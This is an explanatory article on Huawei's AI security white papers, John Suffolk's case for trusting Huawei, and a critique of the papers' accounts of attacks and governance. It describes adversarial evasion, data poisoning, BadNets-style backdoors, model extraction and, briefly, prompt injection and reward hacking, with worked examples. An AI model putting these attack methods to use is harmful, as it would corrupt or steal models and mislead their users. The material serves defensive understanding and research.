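# Huawei's AI security white papers and John Suffolk's case for trusting Huawei's AI

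## Who is John Suffolk, and how did he present Huawei's work on AI?

Huawei is a Chinese technology company based in Shenzhen. It makes telecommunications equipment, smartphones and AI chips, and sells computing power through its cloud service. Since 2018 it has published several papers on AI security, meaning how an attacker might fool, corrupt or steal an AI model and what the model's makers and users can do about it. When the first two came out, the company's head of security and privacy was John Suffolk, a former chief information officer of the British government. Part of his job was to tell foreign governments, journalists and customers why they could trust Huawei's equipment.

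Guo Ping, who chairs Huawei's supervisory board, told new employees that AI is one of the company's biggest growth opportunities, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Sees AI as Major Growth Opportunity, Supervisory Board Chief Says* (2026). Huawei's executives also discuss the dangers of the most advanced models, as Eric Xu does in Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier risks* (2026). The 2018 and 2019 papers deal with the simpler problem of ordinary attackers targeting models that companies already use.

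### From the British government to Huawei

Suffolk was managing director of Britannia Building Society, a British mutual savings and mortgage lender, before spending more than seven years in government, according to *Mr John Suffolk*, his speaker biography for Singapore International Cyber Week. Converge Digest noted that he ran a programme to overhaul the criminal justice system. He then became chief information officer and chief information security officer for the whole government. The Global Initiative Network's *John Suffolk* puts the technology budget he oversaw at £16 billion a year.

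Suffolk announced his departure in November 2010. Three months later he asked the government for permission to take a job offered by Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, and Prime Minister David Cameron cleared him to start on 1 October 2011, according to iTnews' *Huawei hires British government IT czar*. Huawei had reputational reasons for wanting him. Earlier that year it had dropped its purchase of the American firm 3Leaf because a US committee on foreign investment objected. Ken Hu, Huawei's deputy chairman, said the appointment would support the company's "reputation among customers".

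As a British official, Suffolk brought the intelligence service GCHQ together with other departments to discuss how to deal with new vendors. According to *Huawei's Cybersecurity Chief calls for more focus on AI security*, an interview in GovInsider, an Asian magazine on government technology, those talks led to a centre in Banbury where examiners study Huawei's equipment. If that account is right, he helped set up the inspection that he later cited in Huawei's defence.

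Suffolk's first title at Huawei was Global Cyber Security Officer. It later became Global Cyber Security and Privacy Officer (GSPO), and the department under him was called the GSPO Office. Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) sets out the GSPO's duties. The GSPO reports directly to the chief executive, leads the work on security and privacy strategy, oversees that work in research, supply chain, sales and engineering, and promotes communication with governments and customers. The GSPO and the chief legal officer both had to approve HiAI, Huawei's AI platform for phones and other devices, before the company could deploy it. The same person therefore had to look for faults in Huawei's products and persuade outsiders that the products were sound.

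Suffolk left the post sometime between June 2021 and September 2025. Huawei (2021) listed him as GSPO among the speakers at an online event on 9 June 2021, with Sean Yang as director of the office. Yang signs as GSPO in a paper that Huawei (2025) issued on 18 September 2025.

### The papers and who stands behind them

In a company white paper, a firm explains a technical subject and states its own position on it. The paper doesn't have to be reviewed by anyone outside the firm. On the last page of the 2019 paper, Huawei disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of the contents. This is ordinary legal wording, but it is a fair guide to how far readers can rely on the paper's unsupported claims. Security assurance is stronger because it consists of evidence, such as tests, audits and certificates, that a product meets stated security requirements. A white paper can describe such evidence without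 providing it.

During training, a computer adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers fit a large set of examples. During use, which engineers call inference, the finished model takes a new input and returns an answer. Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* describes attacks at both stages. An attacker can slip malicious data into the training set, or slightly alter an input so that the finished model misjudges it.

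The papers, in order of date:

- October 2018: *AI Security White Paper*, a technical survey of attacks on models and defences against them. It has no named author or department.
- September 2019: *Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection*, which adds governance and privacy. The GSPO Office and Shield Lab, a laboratory in Huawei's research arm, appear on the cover.
- September 2024: *Security for AI Systems*, which Huawei includes in a list of its security papers by title and date alone. The 2019 paper is missing from that list.
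- September 2025: *Huawei Computing Infrastructure Security Technical White Paper*, on protecting models and data inside the hardware that runs them. In it Huawei prints forewords by Yang, as GSPO, and by Xiaoyong Zhu, a laboratory director in the research arm.

Suffolk's part in the 2019 paper is unclear. He headed the office named on its cover, but Yang presented the paper at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, where Bao Feng, the director of Shield Lab, also spoke. Huawei (2019) did not mention Suffolk in its announcement. When Verdict, a business technology magazine, covered attacks on AI models that winter, Bao explained them.

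Suffolk's name does appear on the covers of two earlier papers on security in general. In one of them, *Cyber Security Perspectives*, Suffolk (2013) thanked nearly thirty colleagues and described his own role as editing their work. It is fair to hold him responsible for the 2019 paper as head of the department, but nothing shows that he wrote any of it.

### What he said about AI

Suffolk's recorded remarks on AI are few, and the main source is the GovInsider interview. The interview is undated, but it ends with a link to download Huawei's 2019 paper, so it was published in September 2019 or later. It is unclear whether Huawei paid for the piece. It has no sponsor's label, but nothing in it challenges Suffolk, and it directs readers to a Huawei document.

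In the headline, Suffolk calls for more attention to AI security, but most of his quoted remarks are about what AI is and how Huawei uses it. He told the interviewer that AI covers "a very broad spectrum", from "autonomous killing robots" to something simple, and said "we don't see it as a separate product". One of his examples from Huawei's range was a phone with an AI chip that recognises what its camera is pointing at. Another was AI in a mobile network, which monitors traffic so that equipment can use less power in quiet periods and flags odd behaviour that might be a fault or a break-in. The interview also puts the phrase "pragmatic operational thing" in quotation marks, but the rest of that sentence is the interviewer's wording and attributes the view to Huawei.

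Suffolk was describing AI as a feature of other products. Although he did not say so, this implies that the checks Huawei already runs on phones and base stations should also cover the AI in them. Huawei reasoned similarly in the 2019 paper, where it advised against creating new processes for AI risks and based its design principles for AI on its existing ones.

The interviewer also paraphrases claims of savings of up to 20 percent on electricity and up to 80 percent on the time it takes to respond to faults. These closely match figures in the 2019 paper, where Huawei claims a cut of 10 to 20 percent in power consumption and of 80 percent in the time needed to find a fault's root cause, but describes no measurement behind either. The interview therefore adds no independent support for the figures.

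Suffolk said of risk, "Complexity is the mother of evil, it's as simple as that". He was talking about supply chains, infrastructure and interconnected apps, and he recommended traditional remedies, saying officials should ask where their greatest risks lie and install software patches. None of his quoted remarks deals with an attack on an AI model.

The interviewer includes no direct quotes on regulation, but writes that Huawei wants policymakers to act now on AI and that Suffolk sees digitally advanced countries, including Singapore, as well placed to lead. The call for early regulation can be attributed to Huawei with some confidence, and to Suffolk with slightly less.

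### The case he made for Huawei's products

Suffolk had a much fuller argument about Huawei's products in general, which he had been making since at least 2012. Much of the suspicion of Huawei came from its being Chinese, and Suffolk started with the supply chain to argue that buyers can learn little about electronics from the seller's nationality. According to the 2013 paper he edited, up to 70 percent of the components in Huawei's technology came from other companies, and the United States was the largest source at 32 percent. He repeated the point at a press conference in March 2019, saying that buyers can't tell from the name on a box who made the parts inside, according to the text Huawei (2019) published.

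Buyers who cannot judge a product by its country of origin have to rely on checks. In *Cyber Security Perspectives*, Suffolk (2012) wrote that trust "has to be earned and continually validated", and promised to let governments review Huawei's security capabilities. When the 2013 paper came out, he said that more reviewers would mean better products, in remarks carried by Telecom Ramblings. Coda Story reported that he told British members of parliament, "We want people to find things."

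Suffolk complained for years that the industry had no common standard for checking security. In The Register's *The web needs globally backed, verifiable security standards* (2013), he said that technology companies did not want mandatory global standards. He also said that vendors spent money on security only when they had to, because governments and big enterprises were not using their buying power to demand secure equipment. Huawei's stopgap was a list of the hundred things its customers most often asked about security.

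He returned to the subject in an interview at Huawei's analyst summit in Shenzhen, which IT World Canada published as *Huawei security and privacy chief calls for government collaboration*. He said that only a small proportion of customers wrote security requirements into their bidding documents and that governments would have to legislate at some point. He suggested the European Union's data protection law as a model, because it sets a detailed framework and lets companies apply it to their own business. He thought the level of protection should depend on what a device does, with a hospital's wireless insulin pumps getting more than an unimportant sensor, since "you can't put $10 worth of security into $1 device". He said of Huawei, "you give us a certification, we will achieve it".

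The British Oversight Board, which reported each year on the Banbury centre, had found deficiencies in Huawei's software engineering. Suffolk accepted the finding and pointed to Huawei's budget for cleaning up the code, which IT World Canada reported as $2.5 billion and Computer Weekly's *Huawei cyber security chief John Suffolk* as $2 billion. In his account, the system had worked because outsiders found faults and Huawei was paying to fix them.

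This argument has some merit because it does not rely on trust in Huawei's good intentions. Its strength depends on whether outsiders have real access and whether somebody has written the standard. A promise to meet a future standard is little guide to the product on sale today. Inspecting code also cannot rule out the possibility that someone will instruct a company to shut down networks or help with spying, a threat Suffolk himself listed in 2012.

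### How much of it carried over to AI

Huawei's 2019 paper repeats much of Suffolk's earlier wording. His 2012 paper has a heading about security that is "built-in" and not "bolted on", and a page heading in the 2019 paper uses the same phrases. In the 2019 paper, Huawei also promises to achieve any security standard or certification it needs to, in nearly the same words Suffolk used to IT World Canada. The paper repeats the figure of $2 billion, spread over five years, for the company's infrastructure products as a whole, but gives no separate figure for AI.

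The most conspicuous borrowing is the motto "Assume nothing, believe no one, and check everything", which heads the section on verification. Suffolk called it "our current model" in September 2012, and a paper he edited in October 2013 called it a mantra that had "always been" Huawei's. *Case for Huawei in America* (2012), a report on what the company had to offer the United States, has a file name dated 4 September 2012 and already describes an "ABC model" in almost the same words. Ken Hu used the ABC version in a Brussels speech, according to the journalist Bill Bennett in *Huawei cyber security ABC talk*, and the motto is a section heading again in Huawei's *Top 100 cyber security requirements*. It was evidently in circulation within a year of Suffolk's arrival, but he could have either brought it with him or found it already in use.

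In Suffolk's general argument, the checks that count come from outsiders, such as a government's examiners or a certification body. In the 2019 paper, under the same motto, Huawei reviews its own AI systems. It monitors and logs the use of data, collects users' opinions, and looks for evidence that people can explain and trace a system's decisions. These are sensible steps, but the section includes no outside examiner and nothing like the Banbury centre. Standards for checking AI were also missing, and Huawei ends the paper by asking governments and standards bodies to develop new ones.

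A model is harder to inspect than a router, whose source code an examiner can read if given access. Huawei explained in 2018 that a neural network consists only of parameters and has no source code, which makes a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) harder to detect than in a traditional program.

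## What does the 2018 paper say about attacks on AI models, and was it right?

The *AI Security White Paper* is a short survey of outside research. It cites twenty works and reports no experiments by Huawei and no tests of Huawei products. Its account of the attacks was mostly right and still holds up. But the paper got some details wrong, recommended a defence that researchers had already broken, and attributed the attacks to a single cause that does not fit the evidence it cited.

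Huawei begins with five challenges for anyone who designs an AI system:

- Software and hardware security: applications, models, platforms and chips may contain vulnerabilities or backdoors.
- Data integrity: attackers may tamper with the training data or with the inputs to the finished model.
- Model confidentiality: someone who can only send queries to a model may still manage to copy it.
- Model robustness: training examples rarely cover every unusual case, so the model may fail on inputs unlike them.
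- Data privacy: repeated queries may reveal private information about the people whose data trained the model.

### Evasion

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a model's input without changing the model. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example, and it often looks unchanged to a person. Arithmetic on a very simple model shows how a change too small to see could reverse a model's answer.

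Take a linear classifier that sorts pictures of 1,000 pixels into cats and dogs. It multiplies each pixel's brightness, a number between 0 and 1, by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, then adds up the results and a constant. A positive total means "cat". Suppose a picture scores +0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but there are 1,000 of them:

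new score = 0.5 − (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5

The answer is now "dog", although no pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of its range. The attack works because every change pushes the score in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would almost never change the answer, because its ups and downs would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.03.

A neural network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker who knows its parameters can calculate which way to nudge each pixel. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a fast method that nudges all the pixels at once, much as in the example above.

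Evasion also works on physical objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a Stop sign. The stickers made their classifier label it as a different sign, chosen by the attacker, in every laboratory image and in 84.8 percent of video frames from a moving car. They had built the classifier themselves, so the result does not show that a commercial car would make the same mistake. In their best-known example, the Stop sign was classified as "Speed Limit 45". Huawei misreports this as a "No Entry" sign that became "45 km Speed Limit". The Chinese original, Huawei's *AI安全白皮书*, also names the wrong sign, but the kilometres appear only in the English version. The errors are harmless, but they suggest that nobody checked the text against the source.

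Attackers can fool a model without knowing its parameters, which companies usually keep secret. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) found in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. Huawei wrote that this works as long as the two models have the same training data, which understates the danger. Papernot and colleagues trained their models on non-overlapping sets of handwritten digits, and at least 49 percent of the examples made for one neural network still fooled another.

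### Poisoning and backdoors

An attacker who poisons a model corrupts the data it learns from. This is a particular risk for systems that keep learning after release, such as an intrusion detector that retrains on the network traffic it collects. Huawei's main example is a medical system in which attackers who added 8 percent malicious data could change the recommended dose by 75 percent for half of the patients.

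The figure is correct. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) used a dataset of 5,700 patients to predict doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and found that 8 percent poisoning changed the predicted dose by 75.06 percent for half of the patients. Huawei gives the example straight after a remark about deep learning, but doesn't mention that the model was a linear regression, one of the simplest in statistics. It also leaves out the researchers' defence, TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model, sets aside the points that fit worst and refits it. With TRIM, the model's error stayed within 1 percent of what it would have been without the attack.

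Huawei recommends "regression analysis" against poisoning, including a change to the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors. That advice is too vague to rely on. In one test on house prices, Jagielski and colleagues found that with Huber regression, a standard method of this kind, the error was 3.28 times as large as with no defence.

An attacker may also need much less than 8 percent. Ingham reports in *When Models Are Attacked* that Bao Feng of Shield Lab cited UC Berkeley research in which adding 50 items (about 0.008 percent) to a database of 600,000 caused notable distortion.

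Attackers can use poisoning to plant a backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The dishonest trainer adds pictures of stop signs with a small mark on them, such as a yellow Post-it note, and labels them as speed limit signs. The network learns to misread marked signs, but its accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1 percent in the paper's tests, so a customer who checked it only on those would notice nothing. The backdoor survived retraining on Swedish signs.

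Huawei cites this work but describes the attack wrongly, saying that attackers typically implant a backdoor by adding neurons to the network. In the attack that Gu and colleagues designed, the customer specifies the network's structure and the trainer cannot change it. The backdoor therefore has to be stored in the values of the weights, and an inspector looking for extra neurons would not find any.

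### Model extraction

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model repeatedly to copy it or learn about its training data. The cat-and-dog classifier above would be easy to steal if it returned exact scores. An all-black picture would reveal the constant, and a picture with one bright pixel would reveal that pixel's weight, so 1,001 queries would give a perfect copy.

Neural networks have far more parameters, but an attacker doesn't need an exact copy. Papernot and colleagues sent only 800 queries each to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google and trained a substitute on the answers. Adversarial examples made for the substitute fooled Amazon's classifier about 96 percent of the time and Google's about 89 percent. Huawei was therefore right to warn that extraction lets attackers steal the owner's intellectual property and makes evasion easier.

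### The three layers of defence

Huawei's first layer, attack mitigation, pairs each known attack with specific defences. Engineers can filter suspicious items out of the training data to prevent poisoning, or prune neurons that the model doesn't need in the hope of removing a backdoor. They can also train a model to give a distinctive response to a secret input, to help the owner recognise a stolen copy.

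The second layer, model security, is meant to strengthen the model against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. It has three parts:

- Testing finds failures among the cases that engineers try. Huawei concedes that the existing tools use limited public datasets and miss many real situations.
- Verification tries to prove that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Huawei notes that the problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the computing time can become unmanageable for large networks.
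- Explainability covers methods for finding out why a model gave a particular answer, so that engineers can spot flaws in its logic.

The third layer, architecture, is designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes be wrong. Isolation separates the model from the part of the system that acts, so the model's output is only a suggestion. Detection means monitoring for attacks and handing control to a person when the risk is high. With a failsafe, the system falls back on fixed rules or a human when the model's certainty drops below a threshold. Redundancy means running several models so that one model's mistake does not decide the outcome. In Huawei's medical example, a system that is unsure about a drug or a dose, or detects a possible attack, should reply "Consult the doctor".

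This is the most useful part of the paper, because it protects people even if nobody manages to fix the model. But two of its mechanisms are weaker than they look. A failsafe based on certainty helps when the model is unsure, but a good attack produces a confident wrong answer. Bao's example was a picture of a cat that a machine classifies as a dog with 99 percent confidence. A system that confident would not tell anyone to consult the doctor unless a separate detector caught the attack. Redundancy has a similar problem, since an attack on one model often works on the others. When Papernot and colleagues let five different types of model vote, up to 44 percent of the adversarial examples still succeeded, compared with at most 38 percent against the neural network in that group alone.

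Huawei deserves credit for generally not overpromising. It says its defences against evasion "cannot completely defend against all adversarial examples" and that simulated tests cannot guarantee that a system will work in real conditions.

### Two defences that Huawei oversold

Huawei's list of defences against evasion begins with network distillation. An engineer trains one network, records the probabilities it gives to each possible answer, and trains a second network to reproduce them. The second network should then react less to small changes in the input. In early tests, the success rate of known attacks fell from 95 percent to 0.5 percent.

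Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed that distillation makes the usual attack fail by inflating the numbers that enter the network's last step, but doesn't make the network any harder to fool. When they scaled those numbers back down and made two other minor changes, the attack worked again. A month later they published three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried.

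Two years later, Huawei claimed only that distillation reduces the success of "specific attacks", which is true. But a few pages earlier it had described Carlini and Wagner's attack as 100 percent successful, without mentioning that the attack had beaten distillation. Huawei's undated web page *AI-Self Security* still lists distillation without a warning, and Tallam (2025) also recommends it in *Security-First AI*.

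Adversarial training is a better defence. Engineers generate adversarial examples, add them to the training data with the correct labels and retrain the model. Huawei says that this improves accuracy as well as robustness, because the model has more data to learn from. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that adversarial training improved accuracy only when they had few training examples. With the full dataset, it made the model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

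They also explained why making a model safer can reduce its accuracy. A model can reach very high accuracy by combining many weak clues, but an attacker can reverse those clues with tiny changes to the input. A model that ignores them is safer but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. This trade-off can sometimes be avoided. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) improved both with a later method called robust self-training. Still, a company that followed Huawei's advice in 2018 should have expected to lose some accuracy.

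### Is lack of explainability the root cause?

Huawei is wrong to call the lack of explainability "the root cause of security weaknesses" in machine learning, because models that people can fully understand are also vulnerable. Anyone can read all the weights of the cat-and-dog classifier, and the attacker uses them to defeat it. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a simple linear classifier can be more than 99 percent accurate on ordinary inputs and less than 1 percent accurate under attack. The warfarin model that Huawei used to illustrate poisoning was also linear.

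Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues later gave a different explanation for evasion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They traced adversarial examples to patterns in the data that are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. In one experiment, they altered pictures so that a model misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the model's wrong answer. The new dataset looked mislabelled to a person, but a new model trained on it did well on normal pictures, so the small alterations must have contained real information about the categories.

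This theory doesn't cover every case. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separated adversarial examples that exploit such patterns from those that exploit quirks of one particular model. They made examples that did not fool other models trained in the same way, then applied ordinary changes such as flips, crops and small rotations. After these changes, the model classified about 86 percent of them correctly, but it still misclassified about 95 percent of the examples from a standard attack.

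Huawei's claim is more convincing for backdoors, since a network has no source code to inspect. Explainability may also help engineers notice that a model relies on fragile patterns, but a company that made its models explainable would still have to defend them. In the Chinese version, Huawei also gives a second root cause that is at least as plausible as the first: the designers of AI algorithms generally did not consider security threats at the start.

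### Bao Feng's 96 percent

The Chinese summary is also franker about Huawei itself. It says that Huawei's AI security has a long way to go and that the company needs to study how its product lines use AI. The English version says instead that "the industry" has a long way to go, and it doesn't mention product lines.

In 2019, Bao gave a more impressive figure, saying that mutation testing identifies adversarial examples with a 96 percent success rate. He recommended the method, which he described as changing samples and measuring how often the model's answer changes. Adversarial examples are less stable than normal ones. Ingham does not say which test the 96 percent figure came from.

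The likely source is *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2018), which acknowledges a grant in collaboration with Shield Lab and reports a detection rate of 96.4 percent. The match is not perfect, because its method makes small changes to the model, not the sample. Bao's description is closer to an earlier version of the method, in *Detecting Adversarial Samples for Deep Neural Networks through Mutation Testing* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018).

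If this is the right test, 96 percent was the best of several results. It came from the most successful of four ways of changing the model, tested on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits. The table shows how the same technique did on MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

| Dataset | Adversarial examples detected | Normal samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 10.3% |
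| CIFAR10 | 90.6% | 26% |

The false alarms matter a great deal in practice. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the MNIST detector would probably catch it, but it would also flag about 103 of the 999 normal inputs. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

The researchers also used existing attacks, which were not designed to get past this detector. They suggest that the method works because most adversarial examples are just across the boundary between two answers, so a slight change to the model moves them back. An attacker who knew this could push the example further across. The test is respectable research, but it is weak evidence of how well Huawei's products would resist a determined attacker.

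### What the list leaves out

The four attacks Huawei describes still cover most attacks on models that classify or predict. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, groups attacks on such models under evasion, poisoning and privacy. It counts backdoors as a kind of poisoning and model extraction as a privacy attack. Tallam lists two privacy attacks separately: membership inference, which reveals whether a person's data was in the training set, and model inversion, which reconstructs some of that data. Huawei mentions the general danger but doesn't name either attack.

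The paper's main gap is attacks on language models, which NIST covers in a separate part of its taxonomy. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The attacker can do this with ordinary sentences, without access to the training data or carefully calculated noise. Huawei came closest to describing this when it mentioned people who deliberately hold malicious conversations with a chatbot. Most of its specific defences don't help against prompt injection, but isolation does. If a model can only suggest an action and something else has to authorise it, a hidden instruction can do less damage.

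The paper also has very little on harm that an AI system causes without an attacker. The Chinese word in its title, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety from such harm and security against attackers, and Huawei uses it for the security of a model and for the physical safety of people. The English title's "security" describes the contents better, because only one paragraph is about unintended behaviour by the AI itself. In it, Huawei cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei and colleagues and mentions harmful side effects, safe exploration and reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Huawei calls for fundamental research on these problems but proposes no defence against them.

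## What do the papers promise on privacy, responsibility and governance?

In 2018 Huawei wrote mostly about attackers. A year later, Huawei's *Thinking Ahead About AI Security and Privacy Protection* (2019) dealt with a wider range of harms and asked who should prevent them. It sorts the difficulties into three groups:

- Technical reliability: attackers can fool models, people often cannot explain a model's answers, and data can leak. In one of Huawei's examples, doctors agreed with only about half the results of a cancer-screening system because they saw no reasoning behind them.
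- Societal applications: people may misuse AI, train it on biased data or run it without the necessary skills. Huawei mentions fraudsters who clone voices, and immigrants who received poor credit scores because their English was weak.
- Legal requirements and responsibilities: the law often does not settle who is liable, for instance when a self-driving car kills a pedestrian.

### Seven objectives and five levels

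Huawei then sets seven objectives for governing AI:

- System security and controllability: the system is robust, stable and adaptable, and its makers can supply evidence of its security.
- Transparency and traceability: people can explain the system's logic, and records show what it did.
- Privacy protection: personal data is handled in line with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and other applicable laws.
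- Fairness: the system avoids bias, and people can challenge its decisions and seek a remedy.
- Data management: the data is complete, accurate, available and confidential.
- Competence: the provider specifies the skills needed to run the system, and those who develop and deploy it follow that guidance.
- Deployment objective assurance: the system's use is lawful, fair and secure, and fits its stated purpose.

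These are reasonable aims, but Huawei doesn't say how to measure any of them. It doesn't specify how large a difference in error rates between two groups would be unfair, or who would hear a challenge to a decision, so two inspectors could examine the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

Huawei also ranks AI systems by how much they do and adds a protection objective at each level. A system must meet the objectives for its own level and every level below it.

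| What the AI does | Objective added | One suggested measure |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Trustworthy and controllable data sharing | Filter out poisoned data |
| Description or diagnosis | Model self-protection | Scramble outputs to hinder theft of the model |
| Prediction | Explainable results | Choose a model simple enough to explain |
| Assisted decision | Traceable system | Sign the model so that people can trace its source |
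| Automated decision or action | Continuous adaptation to changing conditions | Train several models and check that they agree |

This ranking is flawed because it is based on how much the machine decides, not on how much is at stake. A program that automatically picks the next song ranks at the top, while one that identifies a face as a wanted man's could rank near the bottom, even though the match may lead to his arrest. Explanations become compulsory only at the level of prediction, so a cancer-screening system that counted as "diagnosis" would not need them, despite Huawei's own example.

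The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by their use, which is a better guide to where the strictest checks belong. Ambrose Tang, Huawei's security and privacy chief in Hong Kong, explained this approach in a slide presentation in April 2025 and listed law enforcement and border control among the high-risk areas.

### Which commitments can outsiders check?

Huawei says both the GSPO and the chief legal officer must approve HiAI, and gives this as an example of how it makes privacy decisions in high-risk businesses. The commitment is among the easiest to check, because an auditor could ask for both approvals and compare their dates with the release date. But Huawei did not publish the criteria for approval or disclose whether either officer had ever refused, so outsiders cannot judge how strict the rule is.

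An auditor could also check the promise to spend $2 billion over five years on secure products. The five years should have ended in about 2024, yet one of Tang's slides in 2025 still listed the same amount and period, with no start date. It is unclear whether this was the original commitment or a new one.

Other figures in the 2019 paper can also be checked. It says that Huawei has security agreements with more than 3,400 suppliers and that about 98 percent of its employees passed a privacy exam. These figures show effort, but a supplier that has signed an agreement can still deliver a faulty part.

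The broadest pledges are the hardest to check. Huawei promises to "never harm any country or any individual" and to refuse any request to use its products for malicious purposes, even if it has to close the business. Such a request and Huawei's response would probably both be secret. Huawei also promises never to do anything illegal. If a government lawfully ordered it to help with spying, it might have to break one promise to keep the other. Huawei does not say which promise would take priority.

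Certification gives outsiders firmer evidence. In 2025, Huawei reported that boot firmware and other low-level software for its Ascend AI chips had passed Common Criteria certification. Under this international scheme, a laboratory tests a product against security claims that its developer makes in a document called a security target. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) sets out such claims for MindSpore, its software framework for building and training models. Testing of this kind is close to the outside checking that Suffolk had long recommended. But a certificate covers only the claims in the target, and developers can still use a certified framework to train a model that is easy to fool.

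### Who is responsible for what?

In the 2019 paper, Huawei proposes a shared responsibility model, which divides the duties among five roles:

- Full-stack solution providers, such as Huawei, are responsible for the chips, the software framework and any ready-made models they supply. They must make those models secure, robust and explainable.
- Application developers choose algorithms, adapt models to the customer's purpose and keep them up to date.
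- Deployers put the system to use. They are responsible for its purpose and for controlling risks while it runs.
- Data collectors must obtain data lawfully, respect the rights of the people it describes and maintain its quality.
- Consumers and customers must follow the instructions and give any necessary authorisation, such as consent.

All five share responsibility for privacy, data management and competence, and lawmakers are supposed to write clearer rules. Huawei offers the scheme "for reference purposes", so it isn't binding unless a law or contract includes its terms.

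Suppose a city decides to use street cameras to find wanted people. A local software firm builds a face-recognition system on Huawei's chips and cloud, and the police supply the photographs.

Huawei is responsible for the chip, so if an intruder exploits a flaw in it to alter the model, Huawei is at fault. Huawei is also responsible for a model it supplied ready-made, while the software firm is responsible for one it customised. If the firm retrained Huawei's model on local faces, either company could be at fault for a wrong match, and Huawei gives no rule for deciding which.

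The police are responsible for the data, including whether they obtained the photographs lawfully. Huawei defines customers as those who buy or use the product, which excludes the people walking past the cameras. They count only as people whose rights the data collector must respect, and they have little chance to give or refuse consent. In its *Data Security Governance Practices*, Huawei (2025) puts biometric data in the highest of four protection classes and mentions separate consent as a requirement for sensitive personal data. But those rules apply to Huawei's own business units, not to a city that buys its products.

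Under the model, the city is responsible for the purpose, so if it later adds peaceful protesters to the list of wanted people, the city has broken the rules and Huawei has not.

Responsibility for mistakes is harder to assign. Suppose the cameras check 100,000 innocent people a day. If the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, the police receive 100 false alarms a day. A stricter setting might cut that to one a day, but the system would then miss more of the people the police want. The 2019 paper mentions a real case in which improper settings led software to match government officials with criminals' mug shots, as an example of developers and deployers lacking the necessary knowledge. But Huawei's own competence objective requires the provider to specify what developers and deployers need to know, so a supplier that gave the city poor guidance would share the blame.

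The current terms for Huawei's cloud give customers more of the responsibility. Huawei Cloud's *Shared Responsibilities* states that customers bear "full responsibility" for securing the AI applications they build and must consider the physical safety of any connected devices. They also handle their own security on the AI platform, where the models come from open communities or from the customers themselves. Huawei Cloud looks after the data centres, computing, storage and networks. These terms omit the 2019 duty to make ready-made models robust and explainable.

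The best argument for the shared responsibility model is that only the deployer controls how people use the system. Huawei cannot see whose photographs the police add, and most customers would object if it could. If Huawei were responsible for every use, it would have to monitor its customers' data, which would create a new privacy problem. Dividing responsibility also gives each party a reason to fix the part it controls.

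One objection to the responsibility model is that the supplier answers for very little of what people do with its product, even when the use is easy to foresee. Huawei knows a good deal before the sale. It can ask what the cameras are for, write limits into the contract, refuse to sell or stop providing support. Huawei can keep its pledge to refuse malicious requests only if it can judge a customer's purpose, but the model leaves the purpose to the deployer. This matters because outsiders have reported surveillance uses of Huawei's products. A stronger model would keep the deployer responsible for daily use and make the supplier responsible for checking the buyer and the stated purpose before a sensitive sale.

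### From noise to encrypted data

Huawei's technical methods for protecting personal data have changed more than its principles have. In 2018, it recommended two methods that make it harder for someone querying a model to learn about the model's training data.

One is PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. Engineers divide the training data into separate sets and train a "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on the answers for new examples, and a "student" model learns from the results. Engineers deploy only the student. If all of a patient's records are in one set, they can influence only one teacher. If 100 teachers vote 80 to 20, removing that patient could narrow the vote to 79 to 21 at most, and the answer would stay the same. In a close vote, one teacher could decide the outcome, so PATE also adds random noise to the counts. However, each teacher makes more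 mistakes because it learns from only a hundredth of the data.

The other method, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals. In its basic form, the limit is:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, M is a computation with some randomness, and S is any set of possible results. The formula means that including a person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy.

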